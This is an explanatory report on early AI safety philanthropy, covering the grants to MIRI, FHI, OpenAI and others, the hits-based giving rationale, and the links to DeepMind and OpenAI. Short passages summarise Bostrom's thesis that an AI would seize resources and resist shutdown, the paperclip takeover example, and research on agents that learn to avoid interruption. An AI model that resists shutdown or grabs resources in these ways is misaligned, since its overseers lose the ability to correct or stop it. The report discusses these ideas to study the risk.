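# Landmark Early AI Safety Grants and What They Achieved

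## The grants, the funders and the tests for a hit, a miss or a harm

From about 2000 to 2020, a few wealthy donors and foundations paid for most of the research on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They feared that AI systems might one day match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and that someone might then misuse these systems or lose control of them. At worst, this could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term prospects, which researchers call an existential risk. The technical side of the problem, called alignment, is making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI, but so few people worked on its dangers that a donor with a million dollars could noticeably enlarge the field.

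The recipients ranged from a small philosophy institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. People who follow the subject closely still disagree about whether some of the grants did any good.

### A field with little to go on

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that the field spent about $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By 2016 annual spending had risen to perhaps $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations. Even then, MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four people working full time on safety. These are rough estimates, and they exclude computer scientists whose work in areas such as software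 verification might have turned out to matter for AI safety.

The researchers also disagreed about how to proceed. MIRI worked mostly in mathematics and formal logic and paid little attention to deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Others wanted to start from existing learning systems and make them more reliable in unfamiliar settings, or better at estimating their own uncertainty. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) said it was too early to be confident about which directions would prove relevant.

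The lack of feedback was probably the worst difficulty. A funder fighting lead poisoning can measure the lead in children's blood, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main funder, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that it was hard to know in advance whether such research would reduce the danger. They also saw a substantial risk that others would make the early work redundant by doing the important work later, when the problem was closer and easier to understand. In a May 2016 essay with the same title, the organisation's head, Holden Karnofsky, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within 20 years. He thought the change could also be more than a century away, in which case the work "could easily be futile."

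Funders therefore relied on things they could count. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, who then ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, acknowledged that growing the field might be the wrong strategy but said it "at least gives us something to measure". This kind of work, called field-building, is meant to bring people, institutions and respectability to a subject. Growth is an imperfect measure of success because a field can grow for years without making anyone safer.

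### Who paid

Ordinary research funders mostly did not fund early AI safety work. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that they like prestige, a track record, a clear target and work that fits within one discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. That left private donors and a couple of foundations to provide the money.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, was among the earliest funders. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a fairly weak secondary source, reports that the foundation gave MIRI more than $1,627,000 and that Thiel provided $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006. Based on the *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel seems to have stopped funding AI safety by 2016.

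Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, has given MIRI $1,631,447 in his own name, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. He is also the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI twice that amount. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Open Philanthropy could find no figure in 2015 for the Centre's early budget.

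James Martin, a British writer and information technology consultant, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It was then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid to start FHI, which Bostrom directed.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million to FLI in January 2015. By 2016 he had turned most of his attention in this area to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research in many subjects, is the most conventional funder in the group. In December 2015 it gave £10 million for a new centre at Cambridge (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015).

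Open Philanthropy started late but soon outspent every other funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of its money came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, announced Delo as another donor, but Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after legal charges against him, and Moskovitz and Tuna covered the grants concerned.

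The largest grant was $55 million over five years to a think tank in Washington, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That averages $11 million a year, about six times what the whole field spent in 2014.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Funder | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (until 2013 the Singularity Institute) | From 2006 | About $1.6 million each, over many years | Peter Thiel; Jaan Tallinn | Donations to the institute, some of them to match gifts from smaller donors |
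| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford school that bears his name | Study of "big-picture questions for human civilization" |
| Future of Life Institute | January 2015 | $10 million | Elon Musk | A worldwide research programme to keep AI beneficial |
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy | To pay for good proposals that Musk's money could not cover |
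| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | December 2015 | £10 million | Leverhulme Trust | A ten-year centre on the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Open Philanthropy | To launch the centre and help establish AI safety as a research field |
| MIRI | From 2016 | $15,925,143 in all | Open Philanthropy | Mostly general support, which a recipient may spend as it sees fit |
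| Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 and 2018 | £1.6 million and £13.3 million | Open Philanthropy | Broad support for the institute's research |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | General support, with a partnership on safety and governance |
| Machine learning academics at several universities | 2017 to 2020 | Many grants of different sizes | Open Philanthropy | Safety research in mainstream laboratories |
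| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Open Philanthropy | To launch a think tank on security and new technologies |

Some recipients later received more money. The Berkeley centre got another $11,955,246 in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

### Hits-based giving

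Karnofsky had set out the reasoning behind such grants in "Hits-based Giving", a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. The organisation would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In Karnofsky's example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. Another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, Karnofsky counted the two as equally good. A funder who accepts this can make many grants that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will justify them all.

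Karnofsky therefore dropped several ordinary rules of careful giving. He would not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of experts, because an idea with all of those has probably found funders already. He also gave less weight to avoiding conflicts of interest. He lived with friends from the same intellectual circle and thought that barring their advice would mean losing too much. He instead recommended habits such as learning a subject deeply, backing strong leaders with few conditions, and comparing the best plausible result of a grant with the worst.

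Karnofsky's supporting cases came from the history of philanthropy: the Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill, and conservative donors built a legal movement in the United States. He acknowledged some survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failures. He also noted that the cases showed philanthropy can have large effects, but not that those effects were good.

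The possibility of harm matters a great deal for AI grants. In the $1 million example, the worst result is that the grant achieves nothing. Suppose instead that the risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, a 10% chance of causing 5,000 and an 80% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is now zero, although the possible hit is as large as before. Karnofsky took venture capital as a partial model, but a venture capitalist can usually lose no more than the stake, while a donor's grant can do harm beyond the loss of the money. Karnofsky recognized this danger, writing that in this cause "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good." His examples were alarmist press coverage, premature regulation and hostility from AI researchers.

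Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often the method succeeds and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The funder's own later accounts only partly answer the question. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* lists successes in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, and disappointments in malaria research and pandemic policy, but no AI grants. The omission proves little, since the page offers only a few examples and Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed, when the organisation changed its name, to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". That claim concerns the field's size and leaves open how the grants affected the risk itself.

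### Four questions for every grant

A hit, in what follows, is a grant whose effect was large and good. A miss had little effect, and a harm probably left the world worse off. Sorting the grants this way takes four questions:

1. Did the grant do what its written case promised?
2. What did the recipient produce?
3. What would have happened without the money?
4. Was the effect good?

The written case for a grant is the easiest place to start, but it can mislead. Early private donors often left no detailed case at all. At Open Philanthropy, some staff argued for a grant internally and others turned the argument into a public page, so the published reasons may be less detailed than the real ones. Some promises were also so modest that it was hard to fall short of them. When Open Philanthropy added to Musk's money in 2015, it said it did not expect to know with confidence how far the projects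 were succeeding.

Output includes papers, trained researchers, new institutions and advice to governments. Much of it can be counted. For example, Georgetown's CSET says it had produced more than 120 reports by the time its main funder added $42 million. Spending is a poor substitute for such counts. AI Impacts pointed out that a researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without a matching change in what they achieved.

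A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. No one can observe the world without the grant, so evaluators have to estimate at least two things: whether somebody else would have funded the project and, if not, whether somebody else would have done similar work anyway, perhaps a little later. GiveWell handled the 2015 top-up in roughly this way. Musk had capped his contribution to that round at $6 million, so the extra proposals would very probably have gone without money from the programme, but some applicants would fairly likely have found support elsewhere. When several funders are each essential to a project, each can truthfully claim the whole result, and their claims add up to more than the project achieved. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint credit, is one way to deal with that.

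A grant can do well on all of this and still be a harm. Suppose a donor gives a university $2 million to train twenty students in making AI systems follow instructions. The university trains all twenty, and they publish sixty good papers. No other funder would have paid, so most of them would otherwise have gone into physics. The university has done what it promised, and the grant has produced a lot and made a real difference. But systems that follow instructions are much easier to sell. Fifteen of the graduates join companies that are competing to build more powerful AI, which arrives two years earlier than it would have, before anyone knows how to control it. The donor has paid for capabilities research, work that makes AI more powerful, in the name of safety. The grant's large counterfactual impact makes this worse, because the grant could not have done any damage if it had changed nothing.

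### Outcomes, decisions and open verdicts

Even a clear hit would not show that the funder had decided well, because a reckless donor can get lucky. Karnofsky's risky grant achieves nothing nine times in ten, but those failures do not make it a worse decision. A fair judgment of a decision depends on what the funder knew or could have found out at the time, and on whether anyone thought seriously about the worst case.

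With so few grants, counting hits is a weak test of a funder's skill. A skilled funder who makes twelve independent grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit, has about a 28% chance of getting no hits. A poor funder with a 3% chance on each grant has about a 31% chance of getting at least one. The real grants were also far from independent, because the same few people kept appearing in them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, led a project in FLI's 2015 programme and the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy launched in 2016. He also led the Berkeley branch of the Leverhulme centre (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). If one shared idea about the problem was wrong, several grants would fail together.

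Many of the effects are also not yet settled. The grants were meant to change what happens when very powerful AI arrives, and the 20-year window in Karnofsky's 2016 forecast runs to 2036. If a catastrophe never comes, it will be hard to tell whether safety research prevented it or the danger was smaller than the donors feared. An effect can also change from helpful to harmful, or the reverse. For example, a researcher who trained on a safety grant in 2017 may have since made a company more careful but may later help it move faster, or the other way around.

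## Private donors and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2000 to 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, the founders initially wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a system benevolent and decided that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to the alignment problem.

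The institute's shift from trying to speed up AI to studying its dangers was probably gradual. Its announcement of charity status, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, already listed both "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, and "seed AI", which would improve itself by modifying its own design, among its subjects. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute also launched a programming language, Flare, to help create a superhuman AI. So for a few years it studied the dangers of AI while also trying to speed up its development.

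### Who gave

The institute had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of its tax filings. It then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area under its executive director, Tyler Emerson, and gained Thiel as a donor.

Thiel provided the $100,000 match in 2006 and, according to Live Forever Club, half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. The filings show only $125,000 from him in 2007, perhaps because he paid the rest later. They also show $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell, and the three men gave most of that year's donations. An early draft of the same study, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), concluded that the institute could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support.

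That dependence later weakened. The figures below come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Income from programmes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | $947,787 |
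| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $21,947 | $1,652,563 |

Contributions over these six years came to about $6.6 million. The Thiel Foundation's lifetime total is only a quarter of that, and some of it fell outside this period. An older copy of MIRI's donor list shows $1,085,447 from Tallinn, so at least $546,000 of his $1.6 million total came after 2015.

Smaller donors supplied much of the rest. Soares (2015), by then the institute's director, reported that its summer fundraiser had raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each. The fundraiser brought in about 40% of the year's contributions.

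### What the money paid for

Much of the early money paid for Yudkowsky's time. He received research grants from the institute between 2002 and 2005 and a salary from 2006. The salary was about $80,000 when GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff. This funding supported a great deal of writing, including chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and the Sequences, a long series of essays on human reasoning that he finished in 2009. That year the institute started LessWrong, a website where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. MIRI now describes building such communities as its main work from about 2006 to 2012.

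The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies that it founded with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first took place at Stanford in 2006. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) advertised the next one at $50 a ticket, a price kept low to attract a large audience. That Summit cost $101,577, according to the filings. By 2010 the Summit made a surplus, so donors had subsidised only the early years.

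Research was a smaller part of the work. A visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month in 2011, mostly for room, board and small stipends. Fellows and staff wrote conference papers on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, 22% of that year's budget.

After the 2012 Summit the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, took its present name and turned to mathematical research. This work, which it later called agent foundations, asks how an ideal reasoning agent would form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. Programme income almost disappeared in 2013, and spending fell by nearly half. In October 2013, about seven years after Thiel's first gift, Yudkowsky was planning to write up a list of open problems as quickly as possible while colleagues organised workshops for technical people, according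 to a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013).

### Karnofsky's case against funding it

Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, had doubted the institute for some time. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that it did not look like a strong opportunity for donors to do good. Tallinn defended the institute the next year in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, arguing that the Summit spread important ideas and that research might produce useful safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut an AI down when it behaves unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought some of the institute's work was "like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

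The full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), came out in May 2012 and began with the institute's argument as Karnofsky understood it. Someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and will act to maximize it. People will be unable to stop it, so somebody must work out in advance how to write a utility function that is good for humanity.

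Karnofsky first objected that even an AGI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched on such a system, even after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument for its safety. The argument could contain an error, its definition of safety could leave out something people care about, or the machine could have the right utility function but a wrong picture of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one left no room for experiments.

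He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky believed that an AGI could work like Google Maps, and that such a tool could help people design a safe agent later. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that any AGI must be an agent.

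Yudkowsky had earlier argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to search for an answer. Karnofsky found this vague. Other people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness either. That doesn't follow, since a developer in a hurry might well adopt a safety method that was ready and easy to apply.

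Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's theory would matter only in a very specific future, one that seemed to require a sudden jump to AGI. If AI improved gradually, better tools might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. Programmers might also achieve Friendliness without a separate theory, because they already judged programs such as Apple's Siri by how helpful they were. Karnofsky put the chance at more than 90% that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He expected the institute's work to have no effect on the risk of extinction, but if it did have one, he expected it to increase the risk.

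Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, where he saw few publications per person, few impressive endorsements, poor financial controls and an unearned belief in the staff's superior rationality. He had found no public statement in which Thiel or Kurzweil endorsed the institute's specific views, and Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation however small the chance of success, and suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for a better opportunity.

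Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. In a comment under the published post, he added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. The LessWrong Wiki page *Holden Karnofsky* lists two longer replies, one by Muehlhauser on the institute and one by Yudkowsky on tool AI. The replies did not settle the disagreement, and Karnofsky later guessed that some of it came from deep differences in worldview.

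Karnofsky's critique does not seem to have hurt fundraising, since contributions rose in both 2012 and 2013. It is hard to say whether it helped turn the institute toward research, because the new leadership had begun its reforms before he published it.

### The early statement of the alignment problem

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky went on to lead, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and was unimpressed, but thought the institute had played an important part in clarifying and publicising the alignment problem. It knew of detailed public writing on the problem by MIRI from as early as 2001, and believed that very few others were giving it much attention at the time. Other people had discussed the dangers of advanced AI earlier, but had generally written less about this problem.

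The 2001 writing came about five years before Thiel's first gift, so neither he nor Tallinn can take credit for it, but their money helped spread the idea through the Sequences, LessWrong and the Summits. It reached Karnofsky, among others. Open Philanthropy says that its early conversations with the institute contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which it later made a focus area. If so, a charity spending less than $1 million a year helped attract the field's largest funder, which may be the most valuable result of the early donations.

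The problem would probably have gained attention without these donors. FHI opened in 2005, and Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The donors may have given work on the problem a head start of several years. However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to be associated with it. Even so, the donations look like a success for the money spent, provided that the field that grew from them has done more good than harm.

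### The introduction to DeepMind

The institute's contacts also helped to start DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI companies. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist, was looking for money to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a party at Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investors.

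Other accounts are consistent with this one. Millicosm's *Book Review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, adds that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. An article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers says Hassabis spoke about ways to build AGI at a San Francisco conference in August 2010, which was very probably the Summit. The introduction itself is therefore fairly well established.

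Tallinn's role in funding DeepMind is easier to exaggerate. After the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* appeared, he pointed out that he had not taken part in the first round. His fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Whether DeepMind needed the introduction is less clear. Few investors cared about AI in 2010, and DeepMind was based in London. Hassabis recalled in a 2017 talk, quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), that Thiel had never invested outside the United States. A recommendation from someone Thiel already funded may have mattered a lot. But Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess, so he would presumably have tried another route.

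By the end of 2012, money was much easier to find. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, and Google had just won an auction for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two students with a bid of $44 million. Musk invested in DeepMind around the same time. Some of this interest depended on what DeepMind had built with its first investors' money, but much of it came from wider progress in AI. A reasonable guess is that without Yudkowsky, DeepMind would have started a year or two later, or its founders would have joined a larger firm.

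Even a short delay could have had large effects. When Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, Musk was angry at losing his influence over it, and he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly for that reason. He had other reasons too, including a quarrel with Google's Larry Page over whether AI would destroy humanity, so the institute deserves only a small share of the blame or credit for OpenAI.

The best defence of the introduction is that someone would have built such a company anyway, and that DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously. They turned down a bigger personal payout from Facebook because it would not agree to prohibit military use and have an independent board oversee any AGI. Google accepted both conditions. But the founders still tried to build AGI as quickly as they could, and their success drew in competitors. MIRI now wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human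 AI. By that standard, helping DeepMind get its first large investment was probably harmful.

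## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

While Yudkowsky's institute was raising money in California, a group at Oxford began working on the same subject. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was at Oxford by 2003, had been writing about existential risks since about 2001. When he learned that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future, he made his case to the university's fundraising office. Martin's first grant covered a few people for three years. FHI stayed open for almost nineteen years and received most of its money after 2016, by which time it had already done much of its best-known work.

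### Where the money came from

Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until the end, set out its main sources of money in the final report.

| Period | Amount | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | £1.3 million | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | Starting and running the institute |
| 2012 to 2014 | £1.2 million | Oxford Martin School | Study of long-range technological change |
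| 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million | Amlin, a company that insures other insurers | Research on risks that insurers share |
| Before 2016 | £760,000 | A few private donors | Donations |
| From 2015 | $1.8 million | Future of Life Institute | AI research projects |
| After 2014 | €2 million | European Research Council | Research on decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | £1.6 million | Open Philanthropy | Broad support |
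| 2018 | £13.3 million | Open Philanthropy | Broad support |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million, and 60% of that came from the Martin School. Open Philanthropy's two grants together were more than three times that total. The second was at the time the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute.

In the early years, Martin gave about £200,000 a year, and FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They took on other work to cover costs. Their first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of improving human thinking. Amlin later paid them to study whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. Staff complained that pursuing such grants distracted them from the questions they thought important. They still produced 40 journal papers and five books between November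 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg concedes that some of this work served the grants more than the institute's purpose.

The early money also helped build a community. In November 2006 FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog that grew into LessWrong, so Martin shares the credit for that site with MIRI's donors. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and FHI held a conference on the same subject, where Yudkowsky spoke. Sandberg considers the conference an important step toward an academic field.

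### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began writing a book about existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI soon outgrew the rest. In January 2011, people at an FHI conference on AI read an early manuscript. Hassabis, who had just founded DeepMind, spoke at the conference. Oxford University Press published the finished book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

Much of its argument rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a very capable AI could pursue almost any aim. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any aim would give an AI a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom's best-known example, from an earlier paper, is an AI asked to increase a paperclip factory's output. The AI has no ill will toward anyone, but nobody has given it a reason to stop, so it improves itself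 and turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

By 2020 the book had sold more than 250,000 copies and appeared in 31 languages, according to *AI*, a statement the University of Oxford wrote for a national assessment of research in 2021. Good results in that assessment bring a university money, so Oxford had a reason to describe the book's effects generously. Its evidence that the book changed public opinion is fairly thin, mostly online comments from dozens of readers who said it had changed their minds.

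The book's influence on Open Philanthropy probably mattered more than its sales. Karnofsky named it as one reason he came to believe AI risk was important, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy recommended it to people who wanted to understand its interest in the subject. In October 2020, an Open Philanthropy officer told Oxford that Bostrom's work had directly influenced its decisions. By then Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to the area. MIRI also deserves some of the credit, since it had been talking to Karnofsky for years. But Karnofsky was still arguing against donations to MIRI in 2012, and the book made a case similar to MIRI's more carefully and with a university affiliation.

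Bostrom would probably have written something without Martin's money, since he already had a post at Oxford and had published on existential risk before the institute existed. The institute gave him years without teaching and colleagues who met to discuss the drafts. Without that time and those colleagues, the book might have come out several years later, or AI might have remained one chapter among many. Martin's school gave FHI only £2.5 million up to 2014, and that money also paid for much else, so the book cost remarkably little.

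Bostrom may have described the danger incorrectly. Seth Baum, who works at another think tank on catastrophic risk, said in an interview for *The Misfit Prodigy* that AI seemed to be developing into many systems, and that the picture of a single one breaking out and taking over the world was out of date. He thought it a little harsh to call the forecast a mistake, because meaningful AI did not yet exist when Bostrom made it. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, made a related criticism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many tasks do not need an agent with its own goals, and that an economy of separate AI services could bring many of the benefits with less of the risk. Karnofsky had raised a similar objection about tool AI with MIRI in 2012.

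### Did the book help to start OpenAI?

Sam Altman had just taken charge of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he read *Superintelligence* within a year of its publication. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the magazine version of *The Misfit Prodigy*, he called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Musk also praised it publicly. In December 2015 the two men and several AI researchers launched OpenAI, a company that was trying to build superintelligence. The book's warning about superintelligence may have led them to do so.

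The founders' own messages give only weak support for this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn mostly from a later court case, includes Altman's first proposal to Musk, of 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Neither this message nor the fuller plan he sent in June mentions Bostrom or the book.

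Musk's main worry was also a particular competitor, DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. He had invested in DeepMind well before *Superintelligence* came out and resented losing his influence there to Google, so he would have worried about DeepMind without the book.

It may still have had some effect. Altman's proposal starts from the idea that AI is dangerous enough for someone to consider stopping it. That view was unusual in Silicon Valley in 2015, and Altman had recently read the fullest defence of it. *The Misfit Prodigy* raises the possibility that executives like Altman would have been less alert to the power of such systems if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

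If the founders did take that belief from Bostrom, they ignored much of his advice. OpenAI began by promising to spread AI as widely as possible. Bostrom and two colleagues had modelled a race between AI developers and found that a prize only for the winner could push them to hurry and neglect safety. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as the technology got closer.

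*Superintelligence* was probably a small part of the reason OpenAI was founded, and the sale of DeepMind to Google a much larger part. Altman and Musk had the money, the contacts and a rival they feared, so they would very likely have started something similar without the book. The book may also have contributed to the more cautious parts of the plan, such as Altman's promise that safety would be "a first-class requirement".

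### Technical work on safety

FHI hired its first technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Dewey later ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, so the funder had a former FHI researcher on its staff when it decided to support the institute. This gave it unusually good knowledge of the work but made a detached assessment harder.

*Safely interruptible agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, is a good example of the group's work. A system that learns from rewards may receive less reward when people interrupt it, and may then learn to avoid interruptions. The paper sets out conditions under which an agent would not learn this. Other FHI researchers tried having a person block a learning system's dangerous actions during training, or having the system infer what people value from their behavior.

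This work left the alignment problem unsolved, but it gave FHI's staff papers to present at AI conferences when many AI researchers doubted there was any science in the subject. Sandberg thinks this helped make technical safety respectable, which seems plausible, although other groups were trying to do the same.

FHI's researchers may have mattered more than its papers. Jan Leike worked at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. Every major language model now relies on this method. Developers use it to make their systems refuse harmful requests and to make them pleasant and useful enough to sell. FHI deserves only modest credit for either result, since Leike did the work after he left. Owain Evans and two younger FHI researchers built a test of whether language models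 answer truthfully, which major developers adopted.

### What Open Philanthropy's grants paid for

Open Philanthropy's money came with few restrictions. Staff could set up their own teams, and FHI grew to about 40 people by late 2019, when its office had no room for more desks.

The largest team worked on AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company policies that would matter even if someone solved the technical problem. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to lead it. In 2018 he published a research agenda for the field, and his colleague Jeffrey Ding published a long study of China's AI industry that corrected several common beliefs about its race with the United States. Others proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share any enormous future profits. The team also worked with OpenAI and others on a 2018 report about how criminals and governments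 might misuse AI.

Its effect on policy is harder to judge. Oxford's statement lists three British parliamentary groups that made recommendations after hearing from FHI staff. None of the recommendations was a law, and FHI's influence on them is unclear because committees hear from many people. One committee called for a standing commission on AI after Owen Cotton-Barratt testified in March 2016. A House of Lords committee that had heard from Bostrom asked for more PhD places in AI and machine learning. Oxford counts this as a success, but more places could as easily speed up capabilities research as make AI safer. Oxford also claims some credit for a 2020 OpenAI-led report on how AI developers can prove what they say about their systems. It says Miles Brundage led the FHI contributors, but the same statement's staff list shows his job at Oxford ended in August 2018.

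The team's survival is better evidence of its value. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's rules and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg, a former colleague and hardly neutral, ranks it among the leading organisations in its field. But the centre has outlasted FHI, and others have since set up a network of similar groups around the world. *The Misfit Prodigy* concludes that people would have developed AI governance without FHI, only later and with fewer experts. That sounds right, because governments were bound to take an interest once AI became powerful. A lead of a few years could still matter a great deal if it meant trained people were available when ministers began to ask for advice.

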